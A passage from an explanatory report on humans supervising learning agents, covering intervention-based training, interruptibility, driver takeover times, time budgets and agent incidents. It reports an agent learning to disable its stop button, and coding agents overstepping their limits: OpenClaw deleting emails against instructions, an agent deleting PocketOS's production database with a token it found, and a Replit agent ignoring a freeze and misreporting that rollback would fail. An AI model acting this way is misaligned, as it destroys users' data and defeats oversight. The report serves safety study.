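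This is a problem for any method that treats a lack of intervention as approval. *MILE* (2025) argues that when a person chooses not to intervene, the robot's actions must have been good enough, and that earlier methods wasted this information. That is reasonable for most of a run. In one minute with a single takeover, only 10 of 600 steps (less than 2%) are mislabeled. But those ten steps may be the only examples of what the robot did just before that failure. A network that imitates the whole recording learns to head for the tree before swerving away.

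HG-DAgger avoids the false labels by discarding everything the robot did on its own. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keeps most of this data but gives it different weights. It sorts each step into one of four classes: human demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions just before an intervention. The network then maximises

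Σ w(s, a) × log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action a in state s, and w is the weight of that step. Interventions receive a high weight. The steps just before them receive a low one, so the network barely imitates them. On real robots, Sirius improved success rates by 27% over the best earlier methods.

Giving an action a low weight discourages the network from copying it but doesn't show what the network should have done instead. Engineers also have to decide how many steps before the correction should get a low weight. If the operator took two seconds to react and the engineers down-weight only one, half of the suspect steps still count as good behaviour. If the operator reacted faster than the engineers assumed, they down-weight good actions too.

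Reinforcement learning can also assign blame to earlier actions. RLIF penalizes the last step before the human takes over, but the algorithm also lowers its estimate of earlier actions that tend to lead there. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty ten steps later still counts for 60% of its full size. π∗0.6 uses a second network to estimate how far the robot is from finishing the task. If an action makes the expected outcome worse, the system can mark it as bad even if nobody intervened then. However, it marks every human correction as good, including clumsy or late ones.

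*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied how delay affects learning in simulated driving and a simulated humanoid. It found that late interventions teach an agent to recover from trouble but not to avoid it, and that the agent learns less overall. Long delays occurred without anyone planning them. The expert sometimes failed to react in time, or saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the agent would correct it. In some cases the expert took over too late to prevent a crash.

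In one method, the expert estimates afterwards roughly how late each intervention was. The method then infers that a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover was worse than one that did not, as long as the expert was at least as strict during the stretch without a takeover. From many such comparisons, a network learns a cost for each action and identifies which actions in the period before a takeover caused the trouble. This led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore the delay between a mistake and the intervention. The method relies on the expert's memory, but only for a rough estimate.

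Many modern robots plan a whole sequence of movements, called a chunk, at once, so a very short correction may not cover a full chunk. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) counts a chunk as fully corrected only if a human action is available at every step. With chunks of 16 steps, a correction of 20 steps gives five complete examples, and one of 15 steps gives none.

Good teaching and safe supervision can also call for opposite behaviour. Luo and colleagues (2024) found that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. An operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers may teach it better, but the same delay in a car uses up the time needed to prevent a crash.

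### What the agent learns about being interrupted

Interruptions change how much reward an agent gets from its actions, so they can also change what it learns to do. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors even on dry days, because trips outside often end without a reward. In a worse case, an agent could learn to disable its stop button.

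Whether this happens depends partly on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step they move this estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value available in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q-value of the next action actually taken)

If a person forces the next action, Sarsa includes the consequences in its estimate, whereas Q-learning uses the best action it could have taken, as if the interruption would not happen again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, by which they mean roughly that interruptions do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They also show how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

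Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cases where the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. They find that some common algorithms ignore such changes entirely, while others learn to avoid changes that lower their reward, some much more actively than others. Developers can therefore influence how an agent responds to supervision through their choice of algorithm.

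RLIF and the Twizy experiment train the agent to avoid interventions. This works well as long as behaving well is the easiest way to avoid them. But a robot that never moves may also avoid interventions, unless the operator also intervenes when it stays still. Kendall and colleagues noted that their car might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres such as right turns in Britain. An agent could also settle on mistakes that its supervisor tends to overlook, as the Road Runner agent did when it found the corner where the Blocker failed.

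The opposite danger is that the agent comes to rely on being rescued. Suppose an operator regularly takes over when the robot has half-inserted a memory stick, and finishes the job. The robot receives the reward for success, and its value estimates rise for the states that led there, including the bad grip that made the rescue necessary. It then has little reason to avoid that grip, although it can't complete the task from there alone. Luo and colleagues (2024) warn operators against repeatedly intervening for long stretches that end in success, because this inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable, especially early on.

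Rescues also make a policy's weaknesses harder for engineers to see. In the HG-DAgger runs that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, the operator's repeated rescues probably inflated the policy's success rate during training. Liu and colleagues' data contained only successful runs because a person stepped in whenever the robot was about to fail, and standard algorithms struggled to learn from that data which states were bad.

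A policy has become dependent on human corrections if its success rate drops when the person correcting it leaves. HIL-SERL passed this test, since interventions fell to zero and its robots then succeeded on their own. Engineers can test a robot on a workbench by leaving it alone for a hundred trials, but to test a car in traffic they would have to remove the safety driver before knowing whether the car still needs one.

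## How quickly can a person notice a mistake and take over?

When an automated car has a safety driver, its safety depends on how quickly that person can act. People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but drivers take roughly ten times as long on average to regain control of an automated car. In some experiments, a few drivers never reacted.

### From noticing to steady control

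To correct a mistake, a driver has to notice it, understand the situation, decide what to do, move their hands and feet to the controls, and steady the car. Researchers mostly measure takeover time, which runs from a warning or critical event to the driver's first control input, so it leaves out the time needed to steady the car. Studies commonly count an input once the driver turns the steering wheel 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal through 10% of its travel.

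*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The first four steps overlap, so they are hard to time separately. But many of the studies tested drivers under two conditions, and comparing the results shows what makes a step longer.

Drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to notice a purely visual warning than one with sound. Understanding the situation takes longer when there is more to look at, and surrounding traffic added about half a second. Each of these two figures comes from five or fewer studies. Moving can take longer than all the thinking before it. Drivers holding a phone or tablet needed 1.3 seconds more, while those doing a visual task with their hands free needed only 0.3 seconds more. Deciding is the hardest step to isolate. Tests with difficult choices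 had slightly shorter takeover times, probably because they were also more urgent.

Steadying the car takes much longer. In the 2014 simulator study *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering was stable again.

Drivers can also react quickly but wrongly. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* describes an experiment in which more than three-quarters of drivers steered and accelerated instead of braking after the automation switched off. A third of those drivers later remembered braking. Half of all participants said they did not see the visual warning.

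Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the difficulty of understanding a situation quickly enough to take over in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She noted that operators of industrial plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must act on very little information. A road scene is simpler than a chemical plant, but a driver who looks up from a screen still doesn't know about the car that has been in the blind spot for the last ten seconds.

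### Expected and unexpected hazards

Reaction times depend heavily on whether the person expects to act. The braking figures below come from Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), and the last figure is the average from Zhang and colleagues.

| Situation | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Pressing a button when a light comes on | 0.2 to 0.25 s |
| Braking when the driver knows the signal is coming | 0.7 to 0.75 s |
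| Braking when the car ahead shows its brake lights | 1.25 s |
| Braking when something suddenly enters the road | 1.5 s |
| Taking over from automation | 2.7 s |

The last row isn't a fair comparison for a safety driver, because many participants in takeover experiments were reading or watching videos. But Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that can estimate the time for someone who is paying attention. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time by adding up a term for each condition. For an urgent situation in a car that needs constant supervision, with no distraction, no other traffic and no audible or vibrating warning, the sum is:

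ln(T) = 1.062 − 0.466 = 0.596, so T ≈ 1.8 s

Having to take other vehicles into account adds another 0.182 and raises T to about 2.2 seconds. An attentive supervisor, which is the best case for human supervision, is therefore only a little slower on average than a surprised driver in an ordinary car.

Ordinary drivers can also act before a hazard fully develops, an advantage that reaction times do not capture. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that most people driving manually responded to hazards proactively. When the car steered itself and they only supervised, their first relevant manoeuvre came significantly later and left less time before a collision. A driver can lift their foot off the accelerator because a pedestrian looks as if they might step out, whereas a supervisor has to wonder whether the car has already detected the pedestrian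 and may be tempted to wait to find out.

### People take the time they are given

The average of 2.7 seconds combines very different times. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues included, participants had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car started a 60-second countdown, and participants took 19.8 seconds.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers. According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a simulator, with and without another task, and the car asked them to take over under normal motorway conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had been doing the other task.

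A driver who takes 26 seconds to take over may not need that long. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, drivers took 3.95 seconds on average to take over when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a mistake and the last moment at which any action can still prevent the harm; in these experiments, it usually starts with the warning. When the same study compared two time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds more with the longer one. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. If there is plenty of time, a sensible driver checks the mirrors and adjusts their seat before taking over.

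Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time to take over, but this effect soon levels off. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles to find out how much time drivers should get. An earlier version (Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists an experiment in which mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available to 3.47 when they had 11, then fell to 3.08 when they had 15. In another experiment, drivers were slightly faster with 7.5 seconds available than with 4.5.

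A short takeover time is poor evidence that a handover went well, since people who have to hurry often brake or swerve too hard. A meta-analysis of 51 studies linked shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Part of this link must come from the situations themselves, because drivers take over fastest when a crash is already close.

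Warnings can also come too early, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, then get worse once it is unnecessarily long. They propose that cars predict how long a given driver will need in a given situation and add a margin. Recommendations from the experiments they list range from 5 to 15 seconds, so a single figure for everyone is unlikely to work well.

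### The slow tail

Most of these figures are averages, but the drivers who cause accidents are usually slower than average. Takeover times are skewed to the right, so most people are fairly quick and a few take much longer. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton therefore wanted designers to consider the whole range of times.

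Even twice the average takeover time can be too short for some takeovers. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in dense traffic with no other task had 7 seconds to take over and took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that fitted Zhang and colleagues' collection of averages better than a bell curve, about 1 takeover in 90 would take longer than 7 seconds, and about 1 in 1,000 would take longer than 9. A fleet of cars that needs thousands of takeovers would regularly have some this slow.

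The slowest real responses are probably slower than those measured. Researchers can't record a takeover time for someone who never takes over, so Zhang and colleagues' averages leave out the participants who failed to react before the simulated collision. A simulator study is also unlikely to include a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, and they caution against using their averages to decide how much time is safe.

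UN Regulation 157 allows a rather generous amount of time for planned handovers in cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop by itself, but it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to do so. The original rules, in force since 2021, limited such systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, but kept the 10 seconds. A car travels 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to detect from much farther away that the driver will need to take over.

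The 10 seconds apply when the car detects that it needs help. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system itself to brake or swerve. But a safety driver in a test vehicle is there mainly to catch mistakes that the car does not detect, and those come without a request to take over or a countdown.

### Watching without acting

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour. Citing this line of research, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She considered it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults this way and thought an automatic alarm should do it, though someone then has to notice when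 the alarm fails.

She argued more broadly that automation removes the easy parts of a job and leaves the person with the hard ones. Operators who rarely control the process themselves lose the skill to do so, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. They also have to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes those decisions better than they do. Bainbridge was writing mainly about factories and power plants, where people often have minutes to respond. These problems are worse in a car, where the driver may have two seconds.

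Looking at the danger does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers on a test track supervised a car that seemed to drive itself very reliably. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes two of the three experiments in detail, covering 76 of the drivers. A safety driver in the back seat secretly drove the car, a Volvo, which followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead, roughly 3 seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

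All 76 drivers knew that they had to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, and their instructions mentioned objects in the lane as an example. The car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel reacted no sooner and crashed about as often as the others. Some of those who didn't have to hold the wheel never touched it before the collision.

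After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation, and only those with high trust had crashed. Almost all the drivers who crashed (95%) said they had expected the car to act. These ratings came after the event, so a driver who had just hit a dummy car may have reported more trust than they felt beforehand. Even so, trust explains their behaviour well. They saw the obstacle in time but assumed the car had seen it too, and realised too late that it hadn't.

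The experiment was quite demanding, since even an alert driver had only about 3 seconds to react after the object reappeared. But the object had also been briefly visible about 11 seconds before the car reached it, and 55 drivers avoided it. More than a quarter did not, and whether drivers succeeded depended largely on what they expected the car to do.

### The fast times of test drivers

Records from professional test drivers show much faster takeovers. California required companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report how long their drivers took to assume control after the technology failed. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015 and found an average of 0.83 seconds. Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's averaged 0.84 seconds over 487. *Hands Off the Wheel in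 Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) used two years of reports and found an average of 0.85 seconds across all manufacturers that gave times.

Dixit and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which drivers of test vehicles took 0.82 seconds to brake, and about 0.27 seconds longer in their own cars. Trained supervisors thus seem to react as quickly as people who are driving themselves. However, California measured reaction time from when the car alerted the driver to the failure. This leaves out the time before anyone noticed the problem, which is the dangerous part when a car doesn't detect its own mistake. If a car fails to see a pedestrian, there is no alert, so the official definition gives no starting point for measuring the driver's reaction time.

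The records have other limitations. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times in the first set of reports, while other companies wrote entries like "less than 1 second". Banerjee and colleagues used the upper limit of the range for such entries. They also note that companies could interpret for themselves which failures they had to report. The distribution of times had a long tail, including a Volkswagen case of nearly four hours that was presumably a recording error. Only early versions of the reports had to include reaction times, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), so the reports can no longer be used to check whether the times have changed.

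Both analyses found that drivers reacted more slowly as they accumulated miles in automated mode, and both suggest that growing trust made them less alert. The effect was small. Banerjee and colleagues report correlations of 0.19 for Google's cars and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz's, so mileage explains less than 4% of the variation in reaction times. Bainbridge would have predicted this slowing, but these correlations alone are weak evidence that test drivers become complacent.

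### What training, shorter shifts and monitoring can do

Professional supervisors might do better than the amateurs in the test-track crashes, because they learn what the system gets wrong, practise taking over and are paid to stay attentive. Google's test drivers had to prove themselves on a course that included simulated rain and a roundabout, and could take control whenever they felt it was necessary. According to Dixit and colleagues, Google replayed 69 of its drivers' safety-related takeovers in a simulator and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision without the takeover.

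Practice shortens takeover time, which averaged 2.7 seconds in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, and half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. But part of that gain comes from knowing what is about to happen, and a supervisor on a public road usually doesn't know that. Bainbridge thought that frequent practice on a realistic simulator could make some responses automatic and save time. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. An agent that is still exploring produces such faults more or less by design.

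This training matters more as the system improves, because supervisors get less practice on the job. A driver who would be busy and suspicious in an unreliable car has almost nothing to do in one that makes a serious mistake every few months, yet must react perfectly when it does. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, which would be easy to arrange in a car.

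Shorter shifts address fatigue and the decline in attention after half an hour. They would probably not have prevented the crashes on the test track, where the whole drive took only 30 minutes and the drivers who crashed were looking at the object. Half an hour of flawless driving apparently convinced some of them that the car would handle anything. Very short shifts also mean more handovers between people, and each new supervisor has to learn how the car is behaving that day.

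Monitoring can detect whether a driver is looking at the road or, in a simpler form, whether they are holding the wheel. UN Regulation 157 requires the lane-keeping systems it covers to check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. In the study by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so monitoring would probably prevent the worst cases, such as a driver who is asleep or watching a video. However, the reminders did not make drivers understand that they had to act.

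A more ambitious monitor could detect habits that precede a failure. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined 54 of the test-track drivers and found three warning signs in the half hour before the obstacle appeared. Some drivers looked at the road ahead too little, some stared at its centre without looking around much, and some responded slowly to reminders. The first sign was the most common and was present in 70% of those who crashed. A company could use such signs to take a supervisor off duty before anything goes wrong. However, the researchers developed the method on a small group in a single scenario, and it would also have to work on people who know they are being assessed on camera.

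Bainbridge was stricter about failures that unfold within a few seconds and give no earlier warning. She wrote that these need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

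## When is there enough time to prevent harm?

A takeover time of two seconds is quick enough for some mistakes and far too slow for others. A person can prevent a harm only if

t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_link ≤ T

T is the time budget, which runs out at the point of no return. The first three terms are the times the person needs to notice the problem, choose a response and operate the controls. The last term is the delay of any data link between the person and the machine, which is zero for a safety driver and includes both directions for a remote operator.

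Liang and colleagues call the time left after the takeover the "takeover buffer" and consider a negative buffer hazardous. Their time budget runs until the car would reach the obstacle, so the buffer also has to cover braking or swerving. In the experiments they compared, the budgets researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A budget that only just satisfies the inequality is therefore much shorter than researchers consider comfortable.

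### The point of no return

The point of no return can come well before anything visibly goes wrong. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that crashes when it reaches state 5. In states 1, 2 and 3, at least one action keeps the ship from ever crashing. In state 4 the ship is still undamaged, but every action eventually leads to the crash, so the point of no return is the step into state 4. An irreversible step isn't always catastrophic, since a ship in state 3 can never get back to states 1 and 2 but can still avoid crashing.

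The viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. For the spaceship, it consists of states 1, 2 and 3. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that forbidding only the failure states is not enough, because an agent can obey that rule at every step until it has no permitted action left. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines a critical set, which contains the actions that take the agent from a state inside the kernel to one outside it. A supervisor has to stop these actions. In a locally avoidable catastrophe, the critical action comes just before the harm, but for the car in the icy bend it comes seconds earlier.

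Engineers can try to compute the kernel, as some automatic shields require, but a human supervisor has to judge its edge by eye. Finding that edge is hard even with a computer. In *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023) calculated the latest moment at which a car can start to steer and still avoid the vehicle ahead, without turning more sharply than a driver would want. They used four mathematical models of the car, and the three simpler ones gave inaccurate times in some conditions.

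### Braking from 50 km/h

If the brakes of a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) reduce its speed by 7 m/s every second, the distance it needs to stop once it starts braking is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 m

The car also keeps moving at full speed until someone or something applies the brakes.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (a fast automatic system) | 1.4 m | 15.2 m |
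| 1 s (a quick driver) | 13.9 m | 27.7 m |
| 2.7 s (the average takeover in experiments) | 37.5 m | 51.3 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead and the agent does not react. The car would reach the pedestrian in 2.2 seconds, but it needs 13.8 metres to stop, so the time budget is (30 − 13.8) / 13.9, or about 1.2 seconds. A supervisor who brakes after 1 second stops the car with 2.3 metres to spare. If the supervisor takes 1.8 seconds, the estimate for an attentive supervisor without a warning, the car still hits the pedestrian, but braking makes the collision less severe by slowing the car from 50 to about 40 km/h.

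When the obstacle is another moving car, the required distance depends on what both cars do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their rule for following another car assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up during its response time ρ and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

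d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_accel is the strongest acceleration of the rear car during the response time, a_min is the least braking it then applies, and a_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. Take two cars at 50 km/h with a_accel = 2, a_min = 7 and a_max = 8 m/s². For a response time of 1 second:

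d = 13.89 + 1.00 + 18.03 − 12.06 = 20.86 m

The gap shrinks to 3.5 metres with a response time of 0.1 seconds and grows to 59.3 metres with a response time of 2.7 seconds. If a supervised car kept 59 metres behind the next car in a city, other drivers would soon move into the space.

When a person supervises a learning agent, the agent controls the accelerator until the person takes over. It is therefore quite realistic to assume that the rear car accelerates while the person is still reacting.

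Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will never hit the one in front if it responds as required whenever the gap becomes unsafe. The proof assumes that cars do not roll backwards and that the front car never brakes harder than a_max. A very high a_max makes the assumption safer but the driving more timid. If a_max is infinite, the last term disappears and the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, this raises the gap from 20.9 to 32.9 metres. They argue that such a rule would not allow normal traffic, and that regulators should set reasonable values. Even then, a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot rule out every collision, so the rules are meant only to keep it from causing one.

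### Why averages mislead

A short calculation shows how much the slow tail of takeover times matters. Its numbers are an illustration rather than measurements. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and every mistake leaves 5 seconds. The mean takeover time is 2.8 seconds, which seems to leave plenty of room. The share of responses that come too late is

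P(t > 5) = 1 − Φ(ln(5 / 2.5) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.39) ≈ 0.083

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. About 8% of responses come too late, or some 830 in every 10,000. To reduce this to 1 in 1,000, the budget would have to be 11.7 seconds, and for 1 in 10,000 it would have to be 16.

Averaging the budget is just as misleading. If half the mistakes leave 3 seconds and the other half leave 7, the average budget is still 5 seconds, but the share of late responses rises to about 19%, because the spare time in the easy cases doesn't help in the hard ones. People respond faster when time is short, so the true figure for the 3-second cases would probably be lower. But the distribution also assumes that every driver eventually responds, and some never do.

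### Why exploration leaves less time

An exploring agent deliberately takes unusual actions, most of which are harmless. The supervisor has to decide whether each one is part of the exploration or the start of an accident, and often can tell only by waiting to see what happens.

Suppose a car has 90 centimetres between its wheels and the edge of the lane, and it starts to drift sideways at half a metre per second. If it normally stays within 20 centimetres of its line, the supervisor can recognise the drift as a mistake once it exceeds that distance, 1.4 seconds before the wheels reach the edge. If the agent is exploring with swings of up to 60 centimetres, the supervisor can't distinguish the same drift from exploration until 0.6 seconds remain, which is less than half the time.

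Experienced drivers also rely on warning signs. They know that a child may follow a ball into the road, and that a car wandering in its lane may have a tired driver. They have no such experience with the mistakes of a half-trained network, which may handle a difficult junction well and then steer towards a shadow. Any signs a supervisor learns may stop being useful once the next round of training changes the policy.

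Summer Yue had a similar problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. When it began deleting emails, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she was writing in capitals. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. She took perhaps a minute to understand what was happening. After that, the delay came from the lack of a stop control that worked from her phone. The inequality should include this kind of delay as well as a driver's slowness to brake.

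### When the harm takes a single step

Yue could at least save the emails that the agent had not yet reached, but stopping a fast agent saves less. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's files at that speed. At that rate, about 466 files per second, a user who needed five seconds to notice and stop the agent would lose about 2,300 files.

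If the whole harm happens in one step, people can't interrupt it in time, because the first clear sign of the mistake is the damage itself. This happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send one command, which deleted the live database, and apparently its backups, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

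A supervisor reading along might have become suspicious when the agent used a token from an unrelated file. But the command needed no confirmation, and the supervisor could not have stopped it once the agent had sent it.

Railway recovered the data a few days later, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In the meantime, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday its customers had people arriving to collect cars but no record of their bookings. Crane spent a day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The recovery came too late to prevent this disruption.

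A similar incident in July 2025 shows that users may not know they can undo the damage. According to Fortune (2025), an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

One remedy is to require approval before the agent acts, but this works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent whose commands needed their approval. Partway through, the agent requested approval for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic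 check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Crane would have. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests. Asking for approval probably works best when it is rare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

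The other remedy is a way to undo the mistake. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company has now extended the 48-hour delay to those commands. An agent can still make the mistake just as quickly, but people now have two days to undo it instead of none. Storage costs a little more, and anyone who wants the data erased has to wait.

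An undo has to meet strict conditions to restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or program that acted can restore it without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS failed the second condition because it needed Railway's help. No backup can meet the third condition once an agent has emailed a secret to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility, and provisionally put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these ratings with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 but considered 67 too optimistic and 6 too pessimistic, so even people who study reversibility closely can easily overestimate it.

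Undoing a mistake can also cause a new one. In the same study, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later changes. Merging the versions kept those changes if they were in a different paragraph, but overlapping edits could not be resolved automatically. The longer someone waits to undo a mistake, the more later work they may have to sort out.

### Ways to gain time

Driving more slowly gives the supervisor more time than the change in speed suggests, because it also shortens the braking distance. With the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a car at 30 km/h needs only 5 metres to brake, which leaves a budget of 3 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h. At the Twizy's 10 km/h, the budget is more than 10 seconds. But each kilometre takes longer, the slow car holds up other traffic, and the agent learns little about driving fast, so at some stage it has to practise at the higher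 speed with the shorter budget.

Engineers can also slow down the environment. This is easy in a video game and often possible with software. A limit of ten deletions per second would have stretched the loss of 48,000 files from 103 seconds to 80 minutes, but it would delay legitimate bulk deletions just as much. Railway also lets users collect changes and inspect them together before any take effect, which adds a step each time. Nobody can slow down the other cars in traffic, so the closest equivalent is a test track, where the agent meets few of the surprises it has to learn about.

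A third option is to show the supervisor what the agent is about to do. If a screen displays the car's intended path two seconds ahead, the supervisor can see a turn towards the kerb up to two seconds before it starts. People seem to examine plans more critically than single actions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. But many of those rejections may have been about preferences rather than danger, and a user reading a plan at a desk, unlike the car's supervisor, can take as long as they like.

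In a car, the supervisor would have to divide their attention between the forecast and the road. The forecast also helps only if the agent follows it. An agent that explores by adding random noise at every step cannot predict its path two seconds ahead, so engineers would have to make it choose its exploratory actions in advance. It would still have to be allowed to abandon the plan when a pedestrian steps out, and the supervisor would get no advance notice of what it does instead.

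## What happened when test drivers had to catch mistakes?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. Investigators have reconstructed this crash and several others in enough detail to compare how much time people had to react with what they did. In some cases almost nobody could have reacted fast enough, while in others the driver had plenty of time and did not use it.

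### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The sequence of events below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car or the driver did |
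|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The driver looks down |
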